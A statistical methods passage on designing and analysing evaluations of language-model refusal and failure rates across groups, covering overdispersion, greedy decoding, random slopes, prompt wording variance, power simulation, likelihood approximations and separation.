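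The negative binomial is less useful for repeats because it has no upper limit and its variance always exceeds the Poisson variance, which is already too large for a single prompt. It is better suited to violations per document, where a few documents may contain many.

### Overdispersion that comes from the prompts

Analysts often choose the negative binomial after noticing that the variance of their counts exceeds the mean. That comparison can be misleading if it pools counts from different prompts. In the invented example, the pooled counts have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.5, but the count for a touchy prompt has a mean of 5 and a variance of 2.5.

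Żatuchin found the same reversal in real counts, though of brand mentions rather than failures. In the set of 250 distinct questions, each count was how many of 50 tracked brands an answer named. Among one model's answers to one question, the variance averaged 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean, depending on the model. Pooled across questions, it was 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean, because differences between questions added variance. The pooled counts therefore seem to vary more than a Poisson, even though counts for the same question vary less.

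The low figures probably arose because each question brought up nearly the same brands every time. The 50-brand limit can't explain them by itself. The models named about three tracked brands per answer, so if every brand had been equally likely to appear, the variance would have been about 0.94 times the mean.

These results need some caution. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which uses the protocol in a commercial product. The first version of the paper also reported results from synthetic data, which a cell in the analysis notebook had substituted for the real data. The figures above come from the corrected version, which recomputes the results from the study's answers. In a smaller dataset, two methods of extracting brand names from the same answers gave a variance within a prompt of 0.94 and 2.37 times the mean. Labelling can therefore change the apparent dispersion as well as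 the failure rate.

Żatuchin still recommends a negative binomial mixed model, which the larger dataset doesn't support. The paper's power simulation assumes a mean of 10 and $\phi=2.8$, which implies a variance of 45.7. In the real counts, the closest mean was 11.76, with a variance of 11.94.

Adding the prompt intercept first and then checking for leftover variation makes more sense. Harrison's check divides the sum of the squared Pearson residuals by the residual degrees of freedom, and a result above 1 indicates overdispersion. With one row per prompt, the intercept absorbs most of the extra variation, so the check will rarely show overdispersion. An evaluator who spreads the repeats over several days can use one row per prompt per day. Leftover variation would then suggest that the model or its safety filter changed between days.

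### Near-deterministic decoding

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so most failure counts are 0 or $K$. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature 0, changing only the random seed, and just 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts got more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance), depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to inconsistency in the judge.

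For Llama 3.1 8B, which refused about 80% of the time, these figures give a rough intraclass correlation of refusals above 0.9 at temperature 0. Five repeats then carry about as much information as 1.1 independent responses. At temperature 1, the correlation is about 0.6 to 0.7, and five repeats are equivalent to about 1.3 to 1.5 independent responses. Larsen recommends a single sample per prompt under greedy decoding, and the remaining samples are better used on new prompts.

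Greedy decoding removes noise, but it also changes the quantity being measured. A model that refuses one group's requests 45% of the time and another's 55% of the time under sampling could refuse none of the first group's requests and all of the second's under greedy decoding. Refusal rates of 5% and 40% could both become zero. The average change may be modest in practice. Qwen3.5-9B answered 69% of the JBB prompts it should answer under greedy decoding and 73% under ordinary sampling. To support a claim about what users experience, the evaluator should use the settings that users get.

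When all the counts are 0 or $K$, the data resemble a single yes-or-no response per prompt. In a nested design, such data contain no information about how much prompts differ. Let the failure probabilities $p_i$ have mean $\pi$ and variance $\tau^2$ across prompts. The variance of a single response $Y_i$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_i)=E[p_i(1-p_i)]+\operatorname{Var}(p_i)=(\pi-\pi^2-\tau^2)+\tau^2=\pi(1-\pi).$$

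The prompt variance $\tau^2$ cancels out. One response per prompt gives the same data, with about 10% failures, whether every prompt fails 10% of the time or a fifth of the prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. In *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, a message to a mixed-models mailing list, Bolker (2011) quotes the statistician Peter Dalgaard making the same point. In *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses*, Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007) call this point well known but note that researchers often include such parameters anyway.

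Software may still print an estimate of the prompt variance, and with a logit link the group coefficient can change with that estimate. Leaving out the prompt intercept solves this problem. An ordinary logistic regression gives correct standard errors here because every response comes from a new prompt. If the prompts come in families, the evaluator can still estimate an intercept for each family.

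A crossed design has at least two responses per prompt, one for each group condition, so we can estimate the prompt variance from how often those responses agree. To separate real variation in the gap between conditions from chance, we need several responses per prompt in each condition, and those repeated responses have to vary.

### Which model to use

| Data | Model | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Several repeats per prompt | Binomial, logit link, prompt intercept | Odds ratio |
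| The same, when failures are rare for every prompt | Poisson with $\log K$ as offset, prompt intercept | Rate ratio |
| The same, when failures are common and a rate ratio is needed | Poisson with robust errors clustered by prompt | Rate ratio |
| One response per prompt, nested design | Logistic regression, or Poisson with robust errors, without a prompt intercept | Odds ratio or rate ratio |
| Crossed design with variation left over after the prompt intercept | Beta-binomial, checked against an observation-level effect | Odds ratio |
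| Any number of violations per document or conversation | Poisson, or negative binomial if overdispersed, with length as offset if the rate is constant | Rate ratio |
| One label per turn, or conversations that end at a refusal | Binomial with one row per turn, turn number as covariate, conversation intercept | Odds ratio |

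## Choosing the random effects and the number of prompts

In a crossed design, every prompt runs under every group condition. Suppose an evaluator also has several wordings for each group and combines them with the same prompts. Let $Y_{iw}$ be the failure count of prompt $i$ with wording $w$, out of $K_{iw}$ repeats. The full binomial model is

$$Y_{iw}\sim\text{Binomial}(K_{iw},p_{iw}),\qquad \text{logit}(p_{iw})=\mu_{g(w)}+a_{f(i)}+r_i+s_i\,b_w+c_w.$$

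Here $g(w)$ is the group that the wording signals, $f(i)$ is the prompt's family, and $b_w$ is $-\tfrac12$ for group A and $+\tfrac12$ for group B. The $\mu$ terms are fixed effects. The other four terms are random effects, each with mean zero and its own variance, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ may be correlated.

| Term | What it represents | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_A,\mu_B$ | The typical log-odds of failure in each group | Responses in both groups |
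| $r_i$ | How readily prompt $i$ fails in general | Several responses per prompt |
| $a_{f(i)}$ | What prompts in one family have in common | Several families with several prompts each |
| $s_i$ | How far prompt $i$'s group gap lies from the average gap | Every prompt in both groups, with repeats in each |
| $c_w$ | How far one wording lies from its group's average | Several wordings per group |

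The random slope $s_i$ exists only in crossed designs. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy et al., 2013) explains why with an experiment on reaction times to two types of word. No word belongs to both types, so it makes no sense to ask how much the reaction time to a single word depends on its type, and infinitely many slope variances would fit the data equally well. A nested design therefore needs only the prompt intercept.

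The same reasoning applies when an evaluator asks whether the gap differs between topics. Each prompt has only one topic, so a slope for the combination of group and topic can't be estimated, according to the guideline in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013). The group slope still belongs in the model, because the gap can vary between prompts on the same topic.

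Coding the groups as $-\tfrac12$ and $+\tfrac12$ treats them alike. If the groups were coded 0 and 1 and the model left out the correlation between $r_i$ and $s_i$, it would force group B's failure rates to vary more across prompts than group A's. If the data have one row per prompt and group, an observation-level random effect represents the same variation as the slope, so the model should include only one of them.

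### When the gap varies from prompt to prompt

The arithmetic is simplest with failure rates instead of log-odds. In the invented example, suppose the gap between groups varies across prompts with variance 0.01. The earlier crude pattern produces this variance if, of 200 prompts, 36 are touchy for both groups, 4 only for group A and 4 only for group B. Each group then has 40 touchy prompts and a failure rate of 0.10, so the average gap is zero. The gap is $\pm0.5$ for the eight prompts that are touchy for only one group and zero for the rest, so its variance is $8\times0.25/200=0.01$.

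Another sample of 200 prompts might contain seven that are touchy only for group B and one that is touchy only for group A. The expected gap between the groups in that sample would be 0.015, although the population has no gap. A split at least this uneven happens about one time in twenty.

A model with only a prompt intercept attributes that gap to the groups or to randomness in the repeats. Its standard error is about 0.0071, which gives a p-value of 0.03. Adding the slope raises the standard error to 0.010 and the p-value to 0.13. When there is no true gap, the intercept-only model gives a false positive in about one sample in six, and in more than half of samples with 100 repeats per condition.

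Barr and colleagues also found high false-alarm rates in simulated experiments where 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items under two conditions with no true average difference. When the model had slopes for both people and items, a likelihood ratio test gave false alarms 5.9% of the time with 12 items and 5.6% with 24. With intercepts only, the rates were 44.0% and 49.8%. A traditional test that ignored variation between items had lower rates than the intercepts-only model, at 17.6% and 13.9%.

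These simulations were a harsh test because they drew the slope variances from the same range as the intercept variances and the residual noise. In the invented example, the gap between groups varies much less from prompt to prompt than the overall failure rate does.

### The case against including every slope

*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues against the advice Barr and colleagues drew from this, which was to include every random effect the design allows (the maximal model). In its simulations, 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions. When the random slopes were zero, the maximal model detected a real effect 36.4% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the intercept-only model. The maximal model was also too cautious, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0% instead of 5%.

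Their alternative is to start with the maximal model and remove terms until the fit becomes significantly worse, using a lenient threshold of 0.2. This gave more power than the maximal model when the slopes were small, with a similar false-alarm rate. Barr and colleagues distrust such selection because it may miss a real slope when the dataset is small. They also point out that researchers can choose the selection rule that gives the result they prefer.

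The disagreement matters less for language models than for psychology experiments. Matuschek and colleagues base their argument on studies with few people and items, and say that much larger experiments could be different. A fitted variance can't be negative, so when the true slope variance is zero, the estimate is still above zero about half the time by chance. This widens the interval by about 6% on average with 20 prompts, but only about 2% with 200. If the true slope variance is 0.01, 200 prompts with ten repeats are enough to detect it clearly, so a selection procedure would keep the slope anyway. I would include the group slope in any crossed design of this size without testing for it first.

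A more practical problem is that the fitting software sometimes fails to converge on the best estimates, especially when the model has many variances and correlations. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) calculates that a maximal model with three factors can require 90 parameters, and reports that fitting often fails even for small models. The prompt effects need only three parameters for two groups (two variances and a correlation), but 21 for six groups. An evaluator with many groups can instead give each combination of prompt and group its own intercept, with one variance for all of them.

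If the model still doesn't converge, the correlation between intercept and slope should be removed first. In simulations by Barr and colleagues, removing it did not change the false-alarm rates of 5.9% and 5.6%. It is better to set the order of removal in advance. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, planned to remove the slopes that mattered least to its hypotheses first and the intercepts last. In a group comparison, the group slope matters most, so it should stay even if other terms have to be removed. Matuschek and colleagues note that maximal models usually converge when fitted with Bayesian methods.

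### More prompts or more repeats

Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of failure rates between prompts, $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a prompt, and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance of the gap across prompts. Each condition has $J$ prompts with $K$ repeats.

In a nested design, the two groups have separate prompts. Each group's failure rate has variance $\sigma_b^2/J+\sigma_w^2/(JK)$, and the variances of two independent averages add:

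$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})_{\text{nested}}=2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{JK}\right).$$

In a crossed design, we can subtract prompt by prompt. The observed difference for prompt $i$ is

$$d_i=(p_{iB}-p_{iA})+(e_{iB}-e_{iA}),$$

where each $e$ is the chance error of an average over $K$ repeats and has variance $\sigma_w^2/K$. Anything that makes the prompt fail equally often in both groups cancels. The variance of $d_i$ is $\sigma_s^2+2\sigma_w^2/K$, and averaging over $J$ prompts gives

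$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})_{\text{crossed}}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{J}+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{JK}.$$

With $J=200$, $K=10$ and the invented variances of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.01, the standard error is 0.021 for the nested design and 0.010 for the crossed one. Both designs use 4,000 responses. The table shows how the standard error changes when the evaluator divides those responses differently.

| Prompts per condition | Repeats | Standard error, nested | Standard error, crossed |
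|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.064 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.0077 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0074 |

Keeping the 200 prompts and raising $K$ to 100 would take 40,000 responses and reduce the standard errors only to 0.020 and 0.0074. In the crossed design, spreading the original 4,000 responses over 2,000 prompts also gives a standard error of 0.0074.

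The benefit of crossing depends on how similarly the prompts behave in the two groups. Miller gives the equivalent formula for comparing two language models on the same questions, in which pairing removes twice the covariance of the question scores. In the invented example, the prompts' failure rates in the two groups have a correlation of 0.875. If it were 0.5, the slope variance would be 0.04 and the crossed standard error 0.016. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 says that pairing removes a third of the variance, but the formula gives a half.)

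Writing a good prompt can cost much more than running it, so one repeat per prompt isn't always best. If a new prompt costs as much as $c$ responses, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

$$K_{\text{nested}}=\sqrt{\frac{c\,\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}},\qquad K_{\text{crossed}}=\sqrt{\frac{c\,\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_s^2}}.$$

With $c=20$, the best number of repeats is 5 in the nested design and 10 in the crossed one. *Power contours* (2019) takes the same approach for experiments with people. Its web application measures the cost of recruiting a participant in trials and finds the cheapest combination of participants and trials that gives 80% power.

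When prompts come in families, the gap may vary between families as well as between prompts. Suppose the 200 prompts come from 20 templates, and half of the slope variance lies between templates. The crossed variance is then $0.005/20+0.005/200+0.00005$, and the standard error rises from 0.010 to 0.018. The model therefore needs a group slope for families as well as for prompts. Writing more prompts from the same templates would reduce the standard error only slightly.

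### The wording problem

All the standard errors so far were calculated as if every wording for a group had the same effect. Suppose instead that the failure rate varies between wordings for the same group, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two wordings might then produce failure rates of 0.08 and 0.12.

On the log-odds scale this is a standard deviation of about 0.6. A small shift in a prompt's log-odds changes its failure rate by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. In the invented example $p(1-p)$ averages 0.05, which gives $0.03/0.05=0.6$.

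With $W$ wordings per group, the variance of the crossed gap becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap})=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{J}+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{JK}+\frac{2\sigma_c^2}{W},$$

where $\sigma_c^2=0.0009$ is the variance between wordings, and $K$ is now the number of repeats per prompt and group, divided among the wordings. The last term contains neither $J$ nor $K$, so more prompts and repeats don't reduce it. The last column shows the true gap that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors.

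| Wordings per group | Standard error | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Any number, if wordings have no effect of their own | 0.010 | 0.028 |

With one wording per group, the evaluator would report a standard error of 0.010 when the correct one is 0.044. If the groups didn't differ, the evaluator would still find a significant gap about 65% of the time.

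An analyst cannot detect this from the data, because they determine only the sums $\mu_A+c_A$ and $\mu_B+c_B$. This applies to any refusal study that signals each group in only one way.

Five wordings per group are enough to estimate the wording variance, but only roughly, so a 95% interval should extend about 2.2 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The wordings also need to differ in substance. "I am a Black woman" and "I'm a Black woman" probably have almost the same effect, so five variations of that kind would make the wording variance look smaller than it is.

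Matching the wordings across groups takes fewer wordings than adding unrelated ones to reach the same precision. If each sentence frame appears once for each group, with only the group's name changed, the effect of the frame cancels. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two versions of a frame, a single frame would give a standard error of 0.021, the same as five unmatched wordings. But an evaluator can't estimate that error from a single frame. Matching also doesn't remove the effect of which group name is used, such as "Black" or "African American", so an evaluator has to vary the name separately.

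A second team that reuses the original prompt wordings will reproduce any gap between groups that those wordings cause. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* makes this argument for psychology and recommends that replications use a new and often larger sample of stimuli.

### Measured sources of variation

The variances in the invented example are arbitrary, but several recent studies have estimated real ones. They show how much results vary across prompts, models and repeats, and how much this variation depends on the task, though none of them measures a group gap in refusals.

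In their plastic-bottle study, in which 12 models answered ten prompts 100 times each, Haase and colleagues divided the variance as follows.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For a single model, the first and third rows both contribute to differences between prompts, so the intraclass correlation for originality is $48.5/59.1=0.82$. A model's 1,000 responses therefore carry about as much information about its average originality on similar prompts as 12 independent responses would. For the number of ideas, the correlation is 0.31, and the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 32 independent ones.

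The published interval for the prompts' share of the variance in originality runs only from 35.8% to 37.1%. Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having only ten prompts. If those prompts were a random sample from a normal population, the true prompt variance could be from about half to 3.3 times the estimate. With the other variances held constant, the prompts' share could then be from 21% to 66%.

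Messing estimates the variance from each source and divides it by the number of units in a proposed design, as in the formulas above. One design had 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four instruction wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance in the average score, the interaction between question and model for 10.5%, the choice of model for 6.7% and the wording of the instructions for 2.7%. Asking each question three times, instead of spending the same budget on more questions and wordings, made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

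The low share for wording depends on which wordings count. Messing excluded a fifth version of the instructions because it didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off as a result. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the wording-related share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, since that version no longer tested the same thing. Similarly, a phrase that changes the meaning of the request shouldn't count as another way to signal the group.

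Messing's analysis of the AILuminate safety benchmark attributes less than 0.5% of the variance to repeated judgements of the same response. This doesn't measure how much responses to the same prompt vary, so it doesn't show that one response per prompt is enough. Apart from the choice of judge, the largest sources of variance were differences between items in the same hazard category (20.8%) and judges disagreeing about particular items (16.7%).

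*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a slope hidden by its average. The study tested seven models on 15 language understanding and reasoning benchmarks in 63 languages. One predictor was the number of tokens, or word pieces, that a model uses per word in a given language. On the reasoning benchmarks, its average effect was not clearly different from zero. But the effect varied between models with a standard deviation of about 6 accuracy points, and this variation accounted for 12.1% of the variance in scores. An analysis with only an average effect would not have shown that the predictor mattered for some models.

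In the same study, the combination of model and language accounted for 6.9% of the variance in understanding and 9.4% in reasoning, or about 5 accuracy points. Of these measurements, this is the closest to a group gap that varies between models. If one model's result in each language departs from the general pattern by 5 points, its gap between two languages departs by about $5\sqrt2=7$ points, so a gap measured on one model is weak evidence about the gap on another.

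### Fixed or random models

These studies differ in whether they treat the tested models as fixed or random effects. Messing treats them as fixed, reasoning that researchers choose models deliberately and usually don't want to generalise to a population of models. Uppadhyay and colleagues treat their seven models as random. Haase and colleagues treat their 12 as random to estimate the variance shares, but as fixed to test whether the models' averages differ.

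I think fixed effects are better when there are few models. The regression then estimates a separate group gap for each model, and the conclusion covers only the models tested. A variance estimated from seven models is very uncertain, since the true value could be between 0.4 and 4.9 times the estimate. Uppadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that their prior assumptions pull the seven models' slopes strongly towards the average.

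For a claim about language models in general, the uncertainty must include the variance of the gap across models, divided by the number of models. Treating the models as fixed leaves this term out, so it can't justify such a claim. If the gap has a standard deviation of 7 points across models, the average gap over seven models has a standard error of at least $7/\sqrt7=2.6$ points, even with unlimited prompts.

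### Power analysis by simulation

The variance formulas give a first estimate of how many prompts a study needs. To detect a gap of $\delta$ with 80% power, a crossed design with no wording variation needs

$$J=\left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\sigma_s^2+\frac{2\sigma_w^2}{K}\right).$$

To detect a gap of 0.02 with ten repeats, a crossed design needs 392 prompts and a nested design needs 1,764 per group. If wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the crossed design also needs at least 36 unmatched wordings per group, however many prompts it has.

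*Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives a more general formula of this kind for continuous outcomes. In simulations of designs that should have had 90% power, the power was between 87.8% and 90.2%. A formula is harder to use for failure counts because their variance changes with the failure rate, the normal approximation is poor with only a few wordings, and the planned model may not converge. Simulation can account for all three problems.

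1. Run a pilot with several families, prompts and wordings, and estimate the variance of each random effect.
2. Choose the smallest gap that would matter in practice.
3. Draw random effects for a proposed number of wordings, families and prompts, calculate each failure probability, and draw the failure counts. If a judge model will label the responses, add its errors for each group.
4. Fit the planned model to the simulated counts and record whether the gap is significant. If the model doesn't converge, simplify it in the order chosen in advance and use that result.
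5. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Set the gap to zero and repeat the simulation. About 5% of the results should be significant, and a much higher share means that the model is missing a source of variation.
7. Change the numbers of wordings, prompts and repeats until the cheapest design reaches the target.

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) used a similar procedure because no formula fitted its design, in which each participant rated three of four music prompts. The researchers took an effect size from an earlier sample of 90 people and scaled it to create small, medium and large scenarios. For each scenario, they simulated 250 datasets at every sample size from 20 to 150, in steps of ten. About 80 participants per country gave 80% power in the medium scenario. With 250 datasets, a power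 estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so it is better to simulate 1,000 or more.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, estimates power with a formula or a simulation. The simulation has a setting for the share of items whose difficulty affects both models, which resembles a crossed design with shared prompts. The setting doesn't represent variation between wordings, so an evaluator would have to simulate that separately.

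Evaluators would have less need for pilots if more studies published their variances, and Lin recommends that studies report their numbers of clusters and intraclass correlations. Until more studies do, evaluators should account for the uncertainty in a pilot's estimates. If a pilot with five wordings per group estimates the wording standard deviation at 0.03, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.020 to 0.057. At 0.057, a crossed study with 200 prompts and 20 wordings per group would have a standard error of 0.021 instead of 0.014, so the evaluator should simulate that case before settling on 20 wordings.

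## Fitting the model and reporting the gap

To fit any of these models, the software has to judge how well a set of coefficients explains the failure counts without knowing any prompt's random intercept. A count of three failures in ten could come from an ordinary prompt in a group that fails often, or from a touchy prompt in a group that rarely fails. The likelihood adds up all such explanations and weights each by how common that intercept would be. For prompt $i$ in a nested binomial design, it is

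$$L_i(\mu,\sigma)=\int \binom{K}{y_i}\,p(r)^{y_i}\,[1-p(r)]^{K-y_i}\;\frac{e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;dr,\qquad \text{logit}\,p(r)=\mu_{g(i)}+r.$$

Maximum likelihood estimation multiplies these terms over all prompts and finds the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that maximize the product. As in the speech studies, the integral has no exact solution, so the software approximates it.

### Laplace, quadrature and sampling

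The Laplace approximation finds the value of $r$ at which the integrand peaks and replaces the integrand with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature at that point. This works well when a prompt has many repeats and a mix of failures and good responses. With two repeats and no failures, the integrand is lopsided and a normal curve fits it poorly.

Adaptive quadrature evaluates the integrand at several points spread around the peak and takes a weighted sum. The Laplace approximation is the version with a single point. Stringer and Bilodeau (2022), in *Fitting Generalized Linear Mixed Models using Adaptive Quadrature*, recommend using at least

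$$k=\left\lceil \tfrac{3}{2}\log_m M-2\right\rceil$$

points, where $M$ is the number of clusters and $m$ is the number of observations in the smallest one. They advise against Laplace whenever $k$ exceeds 1.

| Design with 4,000 responses | $M$ | $m$ | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, 200 prompts, 10 repeats per group | 200 | 20 | 1 |
| Nested, 200 prompts per group, 10 repeats | 400 | 10 | 2 |
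| Nested, 1,000 prompts per group, 2 repeats | 2,000 | 2 | 15 |

Spreading responses over more prompts makes the gap more precise, but it also makes the default approximation less trustworthy.

The approximation errors can be large. Stringer and Bilodeau refitted a trial of toenail treatments with 294 patients, some of whom had only two visits. The estimated variance of the patient intercepts was 20.8 with Laplace, 13.6 with five quadrature points and 16.0 with 25. The slope they report hardly changed. But in a survival model for 38 patients with two kidneys each, the coefficient for sex was 0.12 with Laplace and −1.90 with 11 points. Using more points took little extra time in the toenail example (under two seconds per fit), so an evaluator can keep adding them until the estimates stop changing.

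The Laplace approximation can also make intervals inaccurate. In simulations with 100 clusters of two yes-or-no responses, *Fast and Accurate Binary Response Mixed Model Analysis via Expectation Propagation* (2018) found that Laplace intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. For overdispersed counts, *Poisson-Tweedie mixed-effects model* (2020) reports false-alarm rates of 7% with Laplace and 5.6% with five-point quadrature.

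Quadrature becomes impractical when a model has several kinds of random effect. If prompts and wordings are crossed, every response shares its prompt with some responses and its wording with others, so the likelihood no longer splits into one small integral per prompt. The R function `glmer` therefore offers quadrature only for a single random intercept and uses Laplace for everything else. *A sequential reduction method for inference in generalized linear mixed models* (2013) warns that Laplace can distort even the shape of the likelihood when there are nearly as many random effects as observations.

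Adding quadrature points also can't make up for having too few failures. Ju, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature*, simulated collections of four to ten small medical studies with an event risk of 1% in the control arm. In one model with a true odds ratio of 1, quadrature produced an estimate of 250 or more in 14.8% of the fits, compared with 0.3% for Laplace. This is probably because the likelihood in those fits kept rising as the odds ratio grew, and quadrature approximates the likelihood more accurately. Ju and colleagues recommend at least ten events in each arm before using such a model.

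Bayesian sampling avoids calculating the integral. It treats every prompt's intercept as an unknown and draws thousands of plausible combinations of all the unknowns, given the data and a prior distribution for each parameter. The spread of the draws for the group coefficient includes the uncertainty about the intercepts and their variance. Sampling handles crossed effects easily, but when there are few clusters, the result depends heavily on the prior for the variance of the intercepts. Very large variances can also make the sampler slow or unreliable.

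Some people doubt that the extra work is necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small AI evaluations, uses only frequentist methods, although it acknowledges that one of its recommendations favours Bayesian ones. It argues that having no measure of uncertainty is a much greater risk than choosing the wrong method.

### Model formulas

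In the notation of the R packages lme4 and glmmTMB, `(1 | prompt)` gives each prompt a random intercept, and `(1 + b | prompt)` adds a random slope for the group, where `b` is −0.5 for one group and 0.5 for the other. `template/prompt` gives one effect to each template and another to each prompt within it. The last formula is written for the Bayesian package brms.

```
# Nested design
cbind(fail, K - fail) ~ group + (1 | template/prompt)

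# Nested design, rare failures, Poisson
fail ~ group + offset(log(K)) + (1 | template/prompt)

# Crossed design, several wordings per group
cbind(fail, K - fail) ~ b + (1 + b | template/prompt) + (1 | wording)

# Crossed design, many groups
cbind(fail, K - fail) ~ group + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:group)
                        + (1 | wording)

# Nested design, separate prompt variance for each group
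fail | trials(K) ~ group + (1 | gr(prompt, by = group))
```

Every wording needs its own label. If "wording 1" appears in both groups, the software will treat two different sentences as one.

### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, UK AISI describes a complete Bayesian workflow, and its Python package applies it to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. By default, the sampler runs four chains, discards 2,000 warm-up draws from each, and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks that the chains agree, using $\hat R$, which compares the variation between and within chains and should be close to 1.00. The analyst also checks that the sampler reported almost no divergences, which are steps where its path became inaccurate. To help the sampler, some effects are written as a standard deviation times a standard normal variable, so an intercept becomes $r_i=\sigma z_i$.

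One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The estimated success rate is 0.47 (0.44 to 0.49) for coding and 0.84 (0.83 to 0.85) for reasoning. The statistical model estimates overall performance at about 0.66, midway between the two, whereas the average over all items is about 0.78. UK AISI calls 0.78 an overestimate, but it is the right figure for someone who wants the average over items rather than over domains.

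The prior in this example would be a poor choice for comparing small groups. It gives the standard deviation between domains, measured in log-odds, a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1. At a standard deviation of 0.1, 95% of pairs of domains would have an odds ratio below 1.32. The example had thousands of items, which was enough data to outweigh the prior. With the same success rates and only 50 items per domain, the prior would remove most of the estimated gap. An evaluator can catch this problem by simulating from the prior before fitting, as UK AISI recommends, and checking whether gaps of a realistic size ever appear.

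Another example uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 11,650 observations from four language models at different levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A beta-binomial model scored better than a binomial one on WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy. UK AISI attributes this to the binomial model lacking a separate success probability for each task, but the published equations give both models a task intercept. The beta-binomial model adds variation between the combinations of task, model and effort.

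UK AISI also cites the poor fit of a third model as evidence that reasoning effort matters. That model is a binomial without the effort term, so it differs from the best-fitting model in its distribution as well as in the missing term. To test a group gap by comparing models, the evaluator should keep the distribution and random effects the same and remove only the group term.

### Groups with no failures

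Suppose group A has 20 failures in 2,000 responses and group B has none. The best-fitting failure rate for group B is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In this situation, called separation, the software stops searching at some large negative number and prints it as an estimate.

*Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates* (Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using an artificial Poisson dataset in which one category contained only zeros. The category's coefficient was −20.9 with a standard error of 2,242, so the usual test found no evidence for perhaps the strongest predictor in the data. Leaving the category out of the model raised the estimate for another variable from 1.01 to 1.66, when the true value was 1. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) notes that statisticians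 identified the conditions that produce infinite estimates in Poisson models in the 1970s, but that few applied researchers knew about them before 2010.

Köll and colleagues recommend a bias-reducing adjustment developed by David Firth, which gave an estimate of −5.2 with a standard error of 1.4. For a Poisson model with one coefficient per group, the adjustment amounts to adding half a failure to each group's total. In the example with 20 failures in one group and none in the other, the rate ratio becomes $20.5/0.5=41$, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 680 if the failures are independent. The data show that group A fails more often, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of how many times more often.

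An upper limit for group B's failure rate is more informative. If none of $n$ independent units fails, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$. Ten responses to the same prompt are not independent, so it is more conservative to use the 200 prompts as $n$. This gives a limit of 1.5%, compared with 0.15% if all 2,000 responses are counted.

Mixed models have the same problem and can also produce variance estimates of zero or infinity. In *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022) give the example of an experiment on sea stars attacking coral, with ten blocks and four treatments. When one unusual observation is removed, the true maximum-likelihood coefficients are infinite, but two search algorithms nevertheless reported convergence, with intercepts of 15.9 and 15.4.

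The usual remedy is a weakly informative prior, which makes extreme coefficients less plausible without ruling out moderate ones. The estimates can depend on which coefficients the prior is placed on, and therefore on the choice of reference category. With the default normal priors in the R package blme, the same data gave a difference between two treatments of 4.73 on the log-odds scale with one treatment as the reference and 5.75 with the other. These are odds ratios of about 113 and 314. Sterzinger and Kosmidis propose a penalty that gives a log-odds difference of 9.6 with either reference and weakens as the sample grows.

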